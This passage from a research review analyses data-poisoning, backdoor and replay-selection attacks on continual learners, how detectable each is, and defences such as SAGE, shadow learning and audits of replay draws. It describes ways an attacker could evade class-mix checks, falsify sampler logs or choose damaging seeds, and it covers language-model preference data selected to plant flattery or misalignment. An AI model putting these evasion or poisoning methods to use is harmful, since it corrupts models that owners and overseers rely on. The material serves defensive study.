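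But Amnesia's reported class mix barely changed. Going by the reported figures for ER-ACE on CIFAR-10, the mix differed from the buffer's by no more than about one of the 50 replayed images in 95% of steps. By the last task, each step would normally include about five images from each of the ten classes. Even if the sampler had left out one image of the same class every time, the network would still have rehearsed that class with about four images per step. That reduction seems too small to halve the network's accuracy.

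The harm might instead come from which images the sampler picks within each class. Amnesia prefers those with a high loss, and *Integrating Curricula with Replays* (2023) found that replaying only the hardest examples worked worse than replaying the easiest ones or a mixture. However, when Sharshar and colleagues tested parts of their attack separately, a preference for hard examples *improved* the network:

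| What the sampler did (ER-ACE, CIFAR-10) | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal replay | 65.2 | 15.2 |
| Preferred hard examples only | 68.6 | 12.4 |
| Adjusted the class mix without harm scores | 45.1 | 31.7 |
| Full attack | 34.2 | 56.9 |

The third row is the most puzzling. According to the paper's description of the method, if the harm scores don't favour any class, the sampler should keep the normal class mix, so the attack should have no effect. Yet accuracy fell by 20 points, and the class mix moved much further than in the full attack. In a second version of this run, the class mix exceeded a limit that the method is supposed to enforce at every step.

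Sharshar and colleagues describe the run without harm scores as less efficient and easier to detect than the full attack, but they don't explain why it had any effect. Something else in the altered sampler may cause much of the damage.

One possibility is that the sampler kept returning to the same few images, which would in effect have given the network a much smaller buffer. When Shumailov and colleagues reordered training data, repeated batches seemed to do more harm than the order itself. Amnesia also became stronger as the buffer grew, although a larger buffer normally reduces forgetting. This fits the idea that the choice of individual images matters, because a larger buffer gives the sampler more images to choose from within each class.

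But the attack also became stronger when the sampler replayed a larger share of the buffer at each step, which limits how much it can repeat the same examples. That trend must reverse at some point, because an attacker can't choose which examples to replay if the sampler replays the whole buffer every time.

Running the altered sampler with equal harm scores and recording every image it replays would help settle the question. If accuracy stayed near 65%, the drop in the third row probably came from some other difference in that run. If accuracy fell again, the recorded images would show whether the sampler was repeating images or changing the class mix after all. No independent team appears to have replicated Amnesia. The other studies make it plausible that a hostile sampler could do serious harm, but they don't confirm that it could do so while leaving the class mix almost unchanged.

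## Why are selection attacks harder to detect?

Selection attacks seem hard to detect because they leave every training example unchanged. Shumailov and colleagues similarly write that adding or altering examples makes an attack "easier to detect". However, there appears to be no direct comparison of how easily selection and poisoning attacks can be detected. Sharshar and colleagues compared Amnesia with three poisoning attacks, but they measured accuracy and forgetting, not how easily a defender could spot each attack. The claim therefore has to be judged one detection check at a time, using separate studies and some arithmetic.

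### What a content check can find

In principle, a poisoned example is itself evidence of an attack. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tested detectors for backdoors that an attacker plants by changing only labels. On two pairs of classes, the detectors had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. These scores slightly overstate how well the detectors work, because the detectors' ranking reversed once the attacker knew which one was running. Finding more of the poisoned examples also didn't always lead to a better model.

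The *PACOL* results on digits showed that content checks are much worse at catching poisoned examples with faint noise and correct labels, so some poisoning is already nearly undetectable.

Checking the content of examples won't reveal a selection attack, and a biased selection can be hard to recognise even when an auditor examines the selected examples as a group. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) consider a company that publishes a sample of its data to show that its decisions are fair. They built an algorithm that selects a sample to make unfair decisions look fair, and showed mathematically and in experiments that the fraud is difficult to detect. Their auditor sees only the published sample, whereas the owner of a continual learner can also compare the selected examples with the buffer they came from.

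### How much an honest sampler varies

The obvious comparison is between the class mix of a replayed batch and that of the buffer. Sharshar and colleagues use two measures of the difference. If p_c is the share of class c in the batch and b_c is its share in the buffer, then

KL divergence = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / b_c)

total variation distance = ½ Σ_c |p_c − b_c|

Total variation distance and KL divergence are both zero when the batch has the same class mix as the buffer. Suppose a buffer holds ten classes in equal numbers and a batch of 50 has six images from one class, four from another and five from each of the rest. The total variation distance is 0.02, because replacing one image in 50 would make the mixes match, and the KL divergence is about 0.004.

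An honest sampler that draws at random will rarely come that close to an even mix. For a random draw of m examples from C classes, 2m times the KL divergence roughly follows a chi-square distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is C − 1. The expected divergence is therefore about

(C − 1) / (2m) = 9/100 = 0.09

for ten classes and 50 images. The expected total variation distance is about 0.17, or roughly eight images out of place.

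Sharshar and colleagues set the limit for each batch at 0.1. About a third of untampered random batches would exceed that limit under KL divergence, and most would under total variation distance. A team that used this check on a random sampler would soon ignore the alarms. The limit makes sense only for a sampler with fixed quotas, such as exactly five images per class.

The limit is also too loose to catch a crude attack. A sampler could take seven images from each of five classes and three from each of the others in every batch, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Pooling several batches helps, because chance variation shrinks as the sample grows. Over ten batches, or 500 images, the expected divergence of an honest sampler falls to 0.009. A limit of about 0.022 would then flag only 1% of honest samples, and the lopsided sampler would easily exceed it. Sharshar and colleagues check windows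 of ten batches, but they keep the limit at 0.1.

### An attack that is too tidy

On CIFAR-10, the version of Amnesia that limits KL divergence stayed far below its limit. In 95% of steps, the divergence was at most 0.001 to 0.005, depending on the replay method. The attack did nearly as well when the attacker's copy of the buffer's class mix was 500 steps out of date. For ER-ACE, the 95th-percentile divergence rose from 0.001 to about 0.005, and the network's final accuracy rose only from 34% to 37%.

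But these figures would reveal the attack if the system normally drew its examples at random. With ten equal classes, fewer than one random draw in 10,000 comes within one image of a perfectly even mix. A defender who checked for batches that were *too* even, as well as too uneven, would notice the attack almost immediately. The attacker could fix this by adding random variation, so it is a weakness of the published attack and not of selection attacks in general.

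The paper describes its stricter reporting threshold, a divergence of 0.005, as calibrated on clean runs. But the supporting counts match its attacked runs, and an unattacked random sampler would almost never meet that threshold with ten classes. Without figures for an unattacked sampler, readers can't tell how often the check would raise a false alarm.

The CIFAR-100 results have a more basic problem. By the last task, the buffer should hold at least 90 classes, but a batch of 50 images can cover at most 50 of them. If the classes are about equally common, the KL divergence must be at least log(90/50), or 0.59, which is nearly six times the limit the attack is supposed to meet in every batch. Yet the paper reports a divergence below 0.004 in 95% of steps for ER-ACE. The last task makes up about a ninth of the replay steps, too many to all fall in the other 5%. Perhaps the team measured the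 target proportions before rounding them to whole images. The evidence that Amnesia passes a class-mix check is much better for ten classes than for 100.

### How long a small shift can hide

Suppose the attacker imitates chance variation but keeps a slight, lasting preference, equivalent to moving one image in 50 from one class to another. No single batch will reveal it, but the evidence builds up. Each replayed image shifts the logarithm of the odds in favour of tampering by 0.004 on average, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about

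log(100) / 0.004 ≈ 1,150 images

or 23 batches. That is a tiny part of a training run. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the network replayed roughly 300,000 images.

This calculation assumes that the defender knows which class the attacker favours. A chi-square test for any departure from the expected mix would still need only about 3,300 images, or 66 batches, to catch the same shift 90% of the time with a 1% false alarm rate. An attacker could delay detection by changing the favoured class every few steps, but the classes would then all get about the same amount of replay over time, so the attack might do less harm.

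Statistical tests are much less useful against a short attack. Shumailov and colleagues usually needed three to five batches to build their backdoor from natural images, and each batch was the best match among 300 random candidates. Any test that passes 99% of honest batches would pass about 297 of those candidates, so an attacker who knew the test could discard the other three. The evidence for that backdoor is mixed, but a selection attack that succeeds within a few batches leaves too little data for a test that needs dozens of batches.

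### Counting individual examples

Class counts don't reveal bias within a class. Amnesia, for example, could make the system replay the same few dog images over and over while the overall share of dog images stayed normal. Counting how often the system replays each image would reveal this.

If a buffer holds 500 images in ten equal classes and 50 are replayed at each step, an honest random sampler replays each image about ten times in 100 steps, give or take three. The table compares this sampler with two others that take about the same number of images from every class.

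| Sampler | Replays per image after 100 steps | Variance of the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | About 10 | 9 |
| Favours half of each class by 3 to 2 | About 12 for one half and 8 for the other | 13 |
| Always picks the same five images per class | 100 for 50 images, 0 for the other 450 | 900 |

The last sampler would be easy to detect. An honest sampler would miss a given image 100 times in a row with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so even one image in the buffer that was never replayed would be surprising. The middle sampler is harder to detect, because 12 replays is a normal number for any single image. But across 500 images, chance would usually change the variance by only about 0.6, so a rise from 9 to 13 is strong evidence of bias. Amnesia's counts would probably lie between these two extremes, since replaying an image tends to lower its loss, and another image is then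 replayed instead.

Uneven replay counts are normal in some systems that have not been attacked. Prioritised replay favours examples with a high loss, which can make a network more accurate. To check such a system, a defender would have to compare the counts with those the official rule should have produced, which requires a trustworthy record of the losses at each step. The test is much simpler for a system that normally replays examples at random.

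Counting examples also fails to reveal changes in their order. When Shumailov and colleagues sorted individual examples by loss, each one still appeared once per epoch. A defender could try to catch this by checking each batch's average loss. In random batches of 32, that average should vary only about a sixth as much as the losses of individual examples, whereas sorted batches will range from very easy to very hard. If the attacker keeps random batches intact and only rearranges them, the only sign left is a pattern in the losses over time. That attack is harder to spot, but it did little harm when new batches were drawn each epoch.

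All these tests are simple, but machine learning software doesn't usually run them. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examined the random number generators in popular machine learning tools and found none whose developers had run a full set of statistical tests on it. PyTorch includes a chi-square test, but only for a module that its machine learning functions don't use. Some tools also start the generator from a predictable value, called a seed. Keras, for example, uses the same text by default. Anyone who knows the seed can work out the order of the batches.

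Testing the generator is not enough to catch Amnesia, because a malicious sampler can leave a sound generator in place and ignore its output. The defender has to test the examples that reach the network.

### Damage without an obvious cause

An owner who notices the model getting worse may not suspect a selection attack first, because a network with ordinary replay forgets a good deal even without an attack. Someone who had trained on the same tasks before would notice the extra forgetting, since unattacked runs varied by only about a point. But a deployed system usually trains on each sequence of tasks once, so its owner has no normal run to compare it with and might blame a difficult new task or a buffer that is too small.

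The cause may be hard to trace because the sampler often writes the log of what it sampled. Sharshar and colleagues assume that these logs are accurate, and their attack adjusts each batch until it passes a check on its mix of classes. An attacker who controls the sampler could instead replay one set of images and record another. The log is useful only if another part of the system, such as the training process, separately records what it receives.

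Running time won't help much to detect these attacks either. Amnesia added 24 seconds to a run of about eleven and a half minutes, less than the normal variation of 28 seconds between runs.

### Recovering a hidden trait

Some selection attacks aim to teach a language model a trait, and here the defender has more to look for. In logit-linear selection, the attacker chooses preference data that agrees with a hidden instruction. Hu and colleagues, who had replicated this attack on several language models, developed a method called SALVE that searches for the instruction in reverse. Given a dataset, it looks for the instruction that would make an unmodified model fit that data best:

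1. Freeze the model's weights and place a list of adjustable numbers where its instructions would normally go. Adjust these numbers until the model prefers the answers that the dataset prefers.
2. Ask the model to state its instructions in words.
3. Build the answer one sentence at a time, trying many possible continuations and keeping the four that fit the dataset best in each round.

The third step matters because the model often answers with something generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

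The team tested SALVE on the preference data from their replication, which the attack had selected to encourage either flattery or misalignment. They ran SALVE three times on each of the five language models. A separate language model then read each recovered instruction and made five predictions about how the data would change a model's behaviour, and a judge checked whether any prediction matched the hidden trait. They repeated this ten times for each instruction, and the score is the share of attempts with a match.

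| Data | Average score for flattery | Average score for misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the attack | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Selected at random | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The random selection is a control, and it shows that SALVE doesn't find flattery everywhere. However, the small score for flattery came mostly from a run in which SALVE recovered no text. The predicting model still guessed flattery in four of ten attempts, so a moderate score for such a common trait is weak evidence.

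The recovered instructions were often recognisable but rarely tidy. One contained a promise only to compliment the user, followed by a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". Five of the 15 runs on the flattery data scored 0.1 or less, so a defender would need to run the method several times. The results also come from data that researchers built to carry a trait. In another test, they produced lists of numbers by directly altering a model's internal activity instead of giving it an instruction. SALVE identified the hidden trait in only 22 of 108 runs on that test.

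SALVE makes it hard to defend the strongest form of the claim that selection attacks are stealthy, since the selected examples as a group can reveal what no single example does. But SALVE wouldn't help against Amnesia, which teaches no trait that an instruction could describe. It also can't be used to determine whether someone chose the data maliciously, because a dataset chosen without malice might also encourage flattery.

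### The case against the claim

Attacks on the update process can be just as hard to detect by checking the data's content. In the Latent Task Backdoor, for example, the data for every later task is clean. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that when a company pays a cloud provider to train its model, checking the dataset doesn't help if the provider is the attacker, because the company can't be sure which data the provider used.

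An attacker who controls training can also prepare the model for a particular detector. SentiNet finds the part of an image that a model relies on most and tests whether it produces the same answer when pasted onto other images. Guo and colleagues added a loss term that made the model rely on similar parts of triggered and clean images, and SentiNet then barely reduced the backdoor's success. Jia and colleagues found that a malicious provider could evade another detector, Neural Cleanse, by lowering the learning rate for triggered data. An attacker limited to selection would find it harder to prepare a model this way, because they have less direct control over what the network learns.

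Jia and colleagues had more success by giving the same short stretches of training to several providers and comparing the resulting models. When half of the providers were malicious and each planted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them. But honest runs also differ, partly because they process the data in different orders, so the comparison has to tolerate some of the variation that a selection attack exploits. It would also miss a biased sampler that the customer unknowingly sent to every provider, since all of them would return similarly biased models.

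Taking over a sampler also usually means changing code, settings or stored priorities, which many poisoning attacks don't require. Ordinary security measures, such as reviewing code changes and recording who made them, can catch the attacker even if the training data contains no sign of the attack.

The best argument against the claim that selection attacks are harder to detect is that a defender can sometimes check exactly whether a selection was correct. If the defender knows the sampling rule, the seed and the contents of the buffer at each step, they can work out which examples the sampler should have picked and compare them with the ones it did pick. A single mismatch is enough to raise an alarm. This would catch even a backdoor that takes only three batches, because the defender can check every step without running the network. No comparable calculation can show that a slightly noisy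 image is harmless, since that depends on what the network will learn from it.

Defenders can check a sampler's choices against its rule only if the system kept the necessary records. For prioritised replay, these include the losses as well as the seed. A system that wasn't designed to be checked may have no record to compare with. Even with complete records, the check can miss an attacker who can choose the seed. The attacker could try many seeds and keep the one that does the most damage, and the sampler would still follow its rule exactly.

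### Which checks a selection attack evades

The table sets out how well the main checks should work against each kind of attack.

| Check | Data poisoning | Update-pipeline attack | Selection attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting examples and labels | Good against wrong labels, often poor against faint noise | Misses triggers added during training and backdoors planted earlier | Finds nothing |
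| Class mix of one batch | Not designed for this | Not designed for this | Catches large shifts only |
| Class mix over many batches | Not designed for this | Not designed for this | Catches small lasting shifts, but not brief attacks |
| Counts per example | Not designed for this | Not designed for this | Catches repetition and neglect, but not changes in order |
| Accuracy on old tasks | Catches forgetting, but not most backdoors | Misses most backdoors | Catches forgetting, but not its cause |
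| Searching the model for a backdoor | Works in some cases | Works in some cases, but attackers can prepare for it | Could work only if the attack planted a backdoor |
| Repeating the work | Doesn't help if the stored data is poisoned | Can expose altered training | Can expose altered selection if the rule, seed and buffer are trustworthy |

Selection attacks are harder to detect than data poisoning if a team inspects only its training data, because they can leave the stored data clean. Attacks on the update process can do the same, so selection attacks are little harder to detect than those by this method. If the defender searches the finished model for a trigger, a selection attack that only made the model forget is also harder to detect than a backdoor, whether planted through the data or the update process, because there is no trigger to find.

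Selection attacks are not harder to detect than poisoned data when a team keeps independent records of what the network trained on. The team can find most lasting biases by counting what was selected, and can check an ordinary random sampler exactly, but it might still miss a faintly poisoned image. Selection attacks are therefore hard to detect mainly because few systems record or test the selection.

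## Which defences work against which attacks?

Besides detecting an attack, the owner of a continual learner must stop the bad data, code or sampling from harming the model, or repair the model afterwards. How to do that depends mostly on where the attacker interferes.

### Comparing new data with a few verified examples

Filters that look for outliers tend to miss faint noise, and some throw away a lot of good data. Other filters compare the training data with a set of examples known to be clean. They often need 100 to 1,000 such examples, and a single poisoned image in a set of 100 can make at least one of these filters useless.

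Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a much smaller set that deliberately includes some poison. In their main experiments it had 22 images, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two confirmed poisons. SAGE turns every image into a list of 256 numbers, using a network trained on a separate dataset, and gives each training image i a score:

score_i = Σ_j e^(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ_j e^(τ s_ij)

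Here s_ij is the similarity between image i and verified image j, at most 1. g_j is 1 if image j is a poison and 0 if clean, and τ controls how much weight the closest matches get. SAGE discards any image that scores 0.5 or more. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images. It scores 0.83, so SAGE discards it. If its similarity to the poisons were only 0.75, it would score 0.41 and SAGE would keep it.

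SAGE was tested on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons hidden among the 50,000 training images. The first three attacks tested each aimed to get one particular image misclassified. SAGE found at least 480 of the poisons on average and cut the attacks' success rates from as high as 100% to 5% or less. It discarded fewer than 1,000 images, up to half of them clean. In one setting an older filter, EPIC, also cut the success rate to 5%, but it discarded about 20,000 images.

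Backdoors were harder to stop. SAGE reduced the success rate of Narcissus, the clean-label attack that faded quickly in continual learners, from 91% to 13%. It reduced the success rates of three other backdoors, in which the attacker picks the images that will best teach the model the trigger, from 90–94% to 27–46%.

The main difficulty is finding those two poisons. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that alter an image but keep its label. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a perfect inspector would need to examine about 200 random images to find two. An inspector who misses 86% would need to examine about 1,400, and might label some of the missed poisons as clean. The team didn't test how such mislabelling affects SAGE.

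They also tested it only on fixed datasets. In a continual learner, each new task can bring classes with no verified examples, and the attacker can change methods, so the inspection would have to start again. If the attacker has altered every image in a task, removing the poisoned images would leave none to train on for that task.

An older defence, from *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (Umer, 2023), trains the model on a random, clearly visible decoy pattern instead of trying to find the poison. The decoy is meant to overpower the attacker's faint trigger, so that the model classifies even triggered images correctly. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger's shape, size or location, or the attacker's target class. According to the journal version (2024), the defence made replay-based learners considerably more robust on digits and small photographs. But it depends on the trigger being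 weaker than the decoy, so it probably works less well against a visible patch.

### Why a good filter can still fail over time

A filter that catches nearly all the poison in each round of training can still let through enough over many rounds to plant a backdoor. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) calls this backdoor leakage. In federated learning, many participants train on their own private data and send only their model updates to a central server. If three malicious participants contribute in each round and a filter stops 90% of their updates, about 300 still get through in 1,000 rounds. When 3% of participants were malicious, every existing defence tested in the paper eventually allowed the backdoor to work nearly all the time.

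An alternative defence, shadow learning, uses two models. The main model trains on everyone's updates, so it learns the backdoor. The server uses the main model's answer unless that answer is the label the attacker wants, in which case the server uses the shadow model's answer. The shadow model trains from scratch on filtered updates and stops training early.

Stopping early helps because a model learns a rare backdoor more slowly than its main task. When 3% of participants were malicious, the model reached 99% accuracy on handwritten characters while the backdoor worked at most 1% of the time. When 25% were malicious, the model learned the backdoor first, so the shadow model also needs the filter.

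The table compares the attack's success rate, in per cent, under shadow learning and under the best of the other defences.

| Malicious participants | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters: shadow learning | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Characters: best other defence | 98.7 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10: shadow learning | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.7 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-10: best other defence | 75.8 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 88.9 |

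In these runs, all participants had similar data, and the server knew which label the attacker wanted. The defence still worked when the server could rule out only one of the ten possible labels. When participants' data differed, attack success rates rose to between 3 and 11% on characters. They reached 57 to 74% with a more private version of the defence, in which participants send one average over all their data instead of an average for the suspect label.

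Wang and colleagues distinguish their setting from continual learning, despite their paper's title, because their model only has to do well on current data. Whenever the data for the suspect label changes, the shadow model starts again and relearns that label from current participants. A continual learner that had discarded its old examples of the label couldn't do this.

### What weight penalties can and can't guarantee

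Hu and Duan asked whether any penalty on weight changes could defend a continual learner against poisoning. They treat the problem as a game. At each task t, the attacker adds a perturbation η_t to the data, and the defender chooses a matrix H_t that sets how strongly to hold each weight near its old value:

w_t = argmin_w { L_t(w) + ½ (w − w_{t−1})ᵀ H_t (w − w_{t−1}) }

EWC is one way of choosing H_t. The attacker wants to maximise the excess risk, which is how much worse the model does on all the tasks so far than the best single model would. The average squared size of η_t can't exceed a budget M. The defender wants the excess risk to shrink to zero as the number of tasks T grows.

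They prove that no choice of H_t can guarantee this if the attacker poisons a fixed share of tasks and shifts the data in a consistent direction, or if the attacker's noise averages to zero but M grows at least as fast as T.

The proof uses a model with a single weight. Let e_t be the average error in that weight after task t, and suppose the attacker shifts every task's answers by Δ. If c_t is the share of the old weight that the defender keeps at task t, then

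e_T = Δ + (c_1 × c_2 × … × c_T)(e_0 − Δ)

Suppose the correct weight is 5, the model starts at 0, and the attacker adds 1 to every answer. A defender who keeps half of the old weight at each task ends up at 5.99 after ten tasks, almost exactly the attacker's value of 6, while one who never lets the weight change stays at 0. The defender would reach 5 if the product of the c_t, the fractions of the old weight kept at each task, were exactly 1/6, but can't choose that value without already knowing the correct weight.

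In the second case, averaging over T tasks reduces the variance of the noise by at most a factor of T. If the variance before averaging grows as fast as T, some error always remains.

This limit applies to learners that have only their previous weights and the current data, so it doesn't rule out defences that use verified examples. The proof also assumes that the attacker poisons every task, which leaves open whether a defender could stop an attacker who poisons only one in ten.

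Hu and Duan also derive two defences for the remaining cases. The first, a task-to-task check, is for an attacker who poisons only a few tasks. It combines the last two weight changes in a way that cancels the influence of everything earlier. If the result is far above its recent average, the system discards both tasks and restores the weights it had before them. Simply flagging any task that changes the weights a lot can blame the wrong one. If a poisoned task moves a weight from 5 to 9 and a clean task moves it back, both changes are equally large.

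They tested the check on 100 tasks, ten of them poisoned, using a small image network and a large pre-trained one with only its last layer trainable. It caught every poisoned task, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of a run without an attack. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 looked stable even under attack, so monitoring it would not have been enough to detect the poisoning.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. Hu and Duan prove that when K of T tasks are poisoned, the excess risk is at most proportional to K²/T. This ratio is 0.04 when two of 100 tasks are poisoned and 1 when ten are. The proof covers linear regression where every task has the same correct answer and the attacker changes only labels. Real tasks differ, so a legitimate change of subject could also raise the score.

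The full version of the check also stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights. For ResNet18, that would be over 300 trillion, so larger networks need an approximation. An attacker could also poison every second task, so that every pair of consecutive tasks includes a poisoned one. The system would then either discard everything or produce so many high scores that they no longer stood out.

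The second defence is for noise that averages to zero but may appear in every task. The attacker does the most damage by putting the noise where the model is most sensitive, so the defender strengthens the penalty there. Hu and Duan prove that, in one special case, the limit on the error is lower with this defence than with a version of EWC. The defence also reduced the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100.

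In the same experiments, the replay method iCaRL did better than EWC when ten tasks were poisoned, because it kept training on clean stored images, but it did much worse when the noise was in frequent tasks. None of these experiments involved a backdoor, which could cause too small a change for the task-to-task check to detect.

### Protecting the update process

If the attacker changes the training code, filtering the data won't help. A better defence is to control which code and weights the system may use. For each approved file, a reviewer can compute and sign a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The training machine then rejects any file without a valid signature. For weights, the signed record should also include the earlier weights, code and data that produced them.

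This would stop an attacker who alters the loss code after review. It wouldn't stop a malicious library that the reviewer had approved. It also wouldn't stop a supplier who signs a model that already contains a backdoor, since a valid signature shows where a file came from but not whether it is safe.

The owner can also save copies of the model and rebuild from one that predates the attack. If an attacker plants a backdoor in task 8 and the owner discovers it after task 20, the owner can restore the copy saved after task 7 and retrain on the next 13 tasks with clean code. If the learner has discarded the data for those tasks, all 13 are lost. The owner also needs to know when the attack began, and this defence fails if the original model came from the attacker, because no saved copy is clean.

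Removing the backdoor from the current model would avoid these losses, but it is unreliable. Some attackers design backdoors to survive fine-tuning, as in *Flatness aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues revived backdoors that had seemed gone. Rebuilding is generally better if the owner has a trustworthy older version and the data to retrain it.

### Making a replay sampler checkable

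Recalculating a sampler's draws can expose a selection attack, but only if the system keeps trustworthy records. Sharshar and colleagues point out that many deployed systems already log the replayed examples, along with their labels and the rate of replay. The audits they model check only the class mix and the rate. A stricter audit would check every draw:

1. Before the new data arrive, the training team and a second party each choose a secret random number and publish its hash.
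2. Once the contents of the replay buffer are fixed, the team publishes a hash of the buffer. Both sides then reveal their numbers, which together form the seed.
3. The sampler uses the seed and a published rule to choose examples.
4. The training process, not the sampler, records what it receives.
5. The second party recalculates the draws and compares them with this record.

In a toy version with ten stored images, numbered 0 to 9, the two sides reveal 38 and 54, which add up to a seed of 92. For each draw, the rule multiplies the previous number by 21, adds 7 and keeps the last two digits. The first of those two digits picks the image.

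| Draw | Number | Image the rule picks | Image the network received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 7 |

The fourth draw exposes the tampering, even though image 7 is genuine and correctly labelled. (A real system would need a cryptographic generator, because anyone could predict this one.)

The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose a tenth of the images in the buffer are dogs, and an attacker who can choose the seed after seeing the buffer wants three batches of 50 with no dogs. A random batch has no dogs about 0.5% of the time, so getting three in a row would take trying about 7 million seeds, which a computer can do quickly. If the seed were public before the buffer was fixed, someone supplying data could try to place examples where the sampler would pick them.

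The audit needs few resources. In the *Amnesia* experiments on CIFAR-10, a log of the roughly 300,000 replayed images would take up about a megabyte. Checking only a sample of the draws would save little effort and could miss an attack. If an attacker altered three batches, or 150 draws, a random check of 1% of all draws would miss every altered one 22% of the time.

In systems that change their buffer throughout training, the second party would also have to recalculate which examples entered the buffer and which ones they replaced.

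The audit checks only whether the sampler drew the right examples under its rule, so it can't detect a harmful rule that the sampler follows, such as the one that favours the examples most disturbed by new learning. It also can't detect poisoned examples, or a dataset that someone chose to carry a hidden trait before it reached the buffer. The audit fails if the two parties collude or the attacker controls the record of what the network received.

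No published work appears to have tested this audit against *Amnesia*. The audit should catch the attack in a system with a fixed random rule, because *Amnesia* works by departing from that rule.

### Proving how a model was trained

Recalculating the draws shows which examples the network should have received, but not what the training code did with them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks both. The trainer first commits to a dataset and a training program. Each update comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone else confirm that the trainer did the calculation correctly without seeing the private data. The system combines the proofs from every step into one.

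It can choose batches in two ways. In the public version, anyone with the seed can repeat the draws. In the private version, the proof shows that the trainer followed the rule but doesn't reveal which examples it picked. The commitment also covers limits on how much data comes from each source, so a trainer can't exceed them undetected.

A proof like this would expose a sampler that broke its rule or a hidden term in the loss, because the declared program wouldn't contain that term. It wouldn't expose a poisoned dataset, because training on one can follow the declared program exactly.

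Akgül and colleagues also explain why the trainer has to commit in advance. Tests on a finished model can't reliably show whether a particular example was in its training data. Special hardware can confirm which code ran, but it can't show on its own which data the trainer used.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes work on proofs of training as still at an early stage, with researchers beginning to formalise the problem and build prototypes. One group has measured which parts of training take the most computation to prove, and another project, Kaizen, combines proofs across many steps more efficiently. Akgül and colleagues' system handles only fine-tuning of a small set of added weights, and it replaces some calculations with approximations that are easier to prove. For an ordinary replay sampler, recalculating the draws is much simpler than proving them correct.

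### Testing old tasks and rolling back

Some damage will get past all of these defences. An owner can limit it by testing each updated model on old tasks and restoring the previous version if accuracy drops too far. This works against forgetting from any cause, including bad luck, and needs very little data. If a model is 80% accurate on a task, its score on 500 test images will typically vary by about 1.8 percentage points by chance. With 50 images, the variation is about 5.7 points, which is still small compared with the forgetting that *Amnesia* caused.

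The test examples should come from a trusted source and stay out of the attacker's reach, because Pawlak and colleagues found that test data split off from a poisoned task can hide the damage. The owner should also compare each update with the best earlier result, not just the previous one. Otherwise, an attack that lowers the score by one point per update would pass a five-point limit every time and still lower the score by 20 points over 20 updates.

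These tests usually miss a dormant backdoor, even one with a natural trigger. If the trigger appears in one input in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of including it, and even then the model would give just one wrong answer. If the tests missed the backdoor, the system would keep the model and might save it as a trusted copy. Owners should therefore keep several old versions, and not delete one just because its successor passed.

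The table shows which defences have supporting evidence. "Proposed" means that a defence should work in principle but doesn't appear to have a published test against that kind of attack.

| Defence | Altered examples | Altered update process | Altered selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering with verified examples (SAGE) | Tested on fixed datasets; stopped targeted attacks and weakened backdoors | No help if the stored data is clean | No help |
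| Visible decoy | Tested on replay-based learners, against faint triggers | Untested | No help |
| Shadow learning | Tested in federated learning only | Untested | No help |
| Task-to-task check | Tested; caught ten poisoned tasks out of ten | Untested | Untested |
| Stronger penalties on sensitive features | Tested against noise that averages to zero | Untested | Untested |
| Signed code and weights | No help | Proposed; misses approved files that are malicious | Proposed; catches a replaced sampler |
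| Repeating training with several providers | No help | Tested on outsourced training | Proposed; misses a biased sampler sent to everyone |
| Backdoor removal | Tested; the backdoor can often be revived | Tested; some attacks resist it | Untested |
| Rebuilding from a trusted copy | Proposed; needs clean data | Proposed; needs the later data | Proposed; needs the later data |
| Recalculating replay draws | No help | No help | Proposed; misses harmful rules |
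| Proofs of training | No help | Prototypes only | Prototypes only |
| Tests on old tasks, with rollback | Proposed; limits forgetting but misses backdoors | Proposed; limits forgetting but misses backdoors | Proposed; limits forgetting but misses backdoors |

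## How realistic are these attacks?

Poisoning public data is cheap, and people have often tried to manipulate systems that learn from their users. But most attacks in the research need more access, such as a copy of the current model or control of the training code or a large share of a task's data. How realistic these attacks are depends on who can get that access.

### Buying a share of the training data

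The best evidence on what outsiders can do comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. If the domain in one of these addresses expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different images to anyone who downloads the dataset afterward.

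At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of each of the ten datasets the team examined, depending on the dataset. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

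To check that people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

To test what such an attacker could achieve, they replaced 1,000 images, or one in 400,000, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The attack changed how the model classified a chosen image 60% of the time. The attacker in this test couldn't edit captions, so the team replaced images whose existing captions suited the attack.

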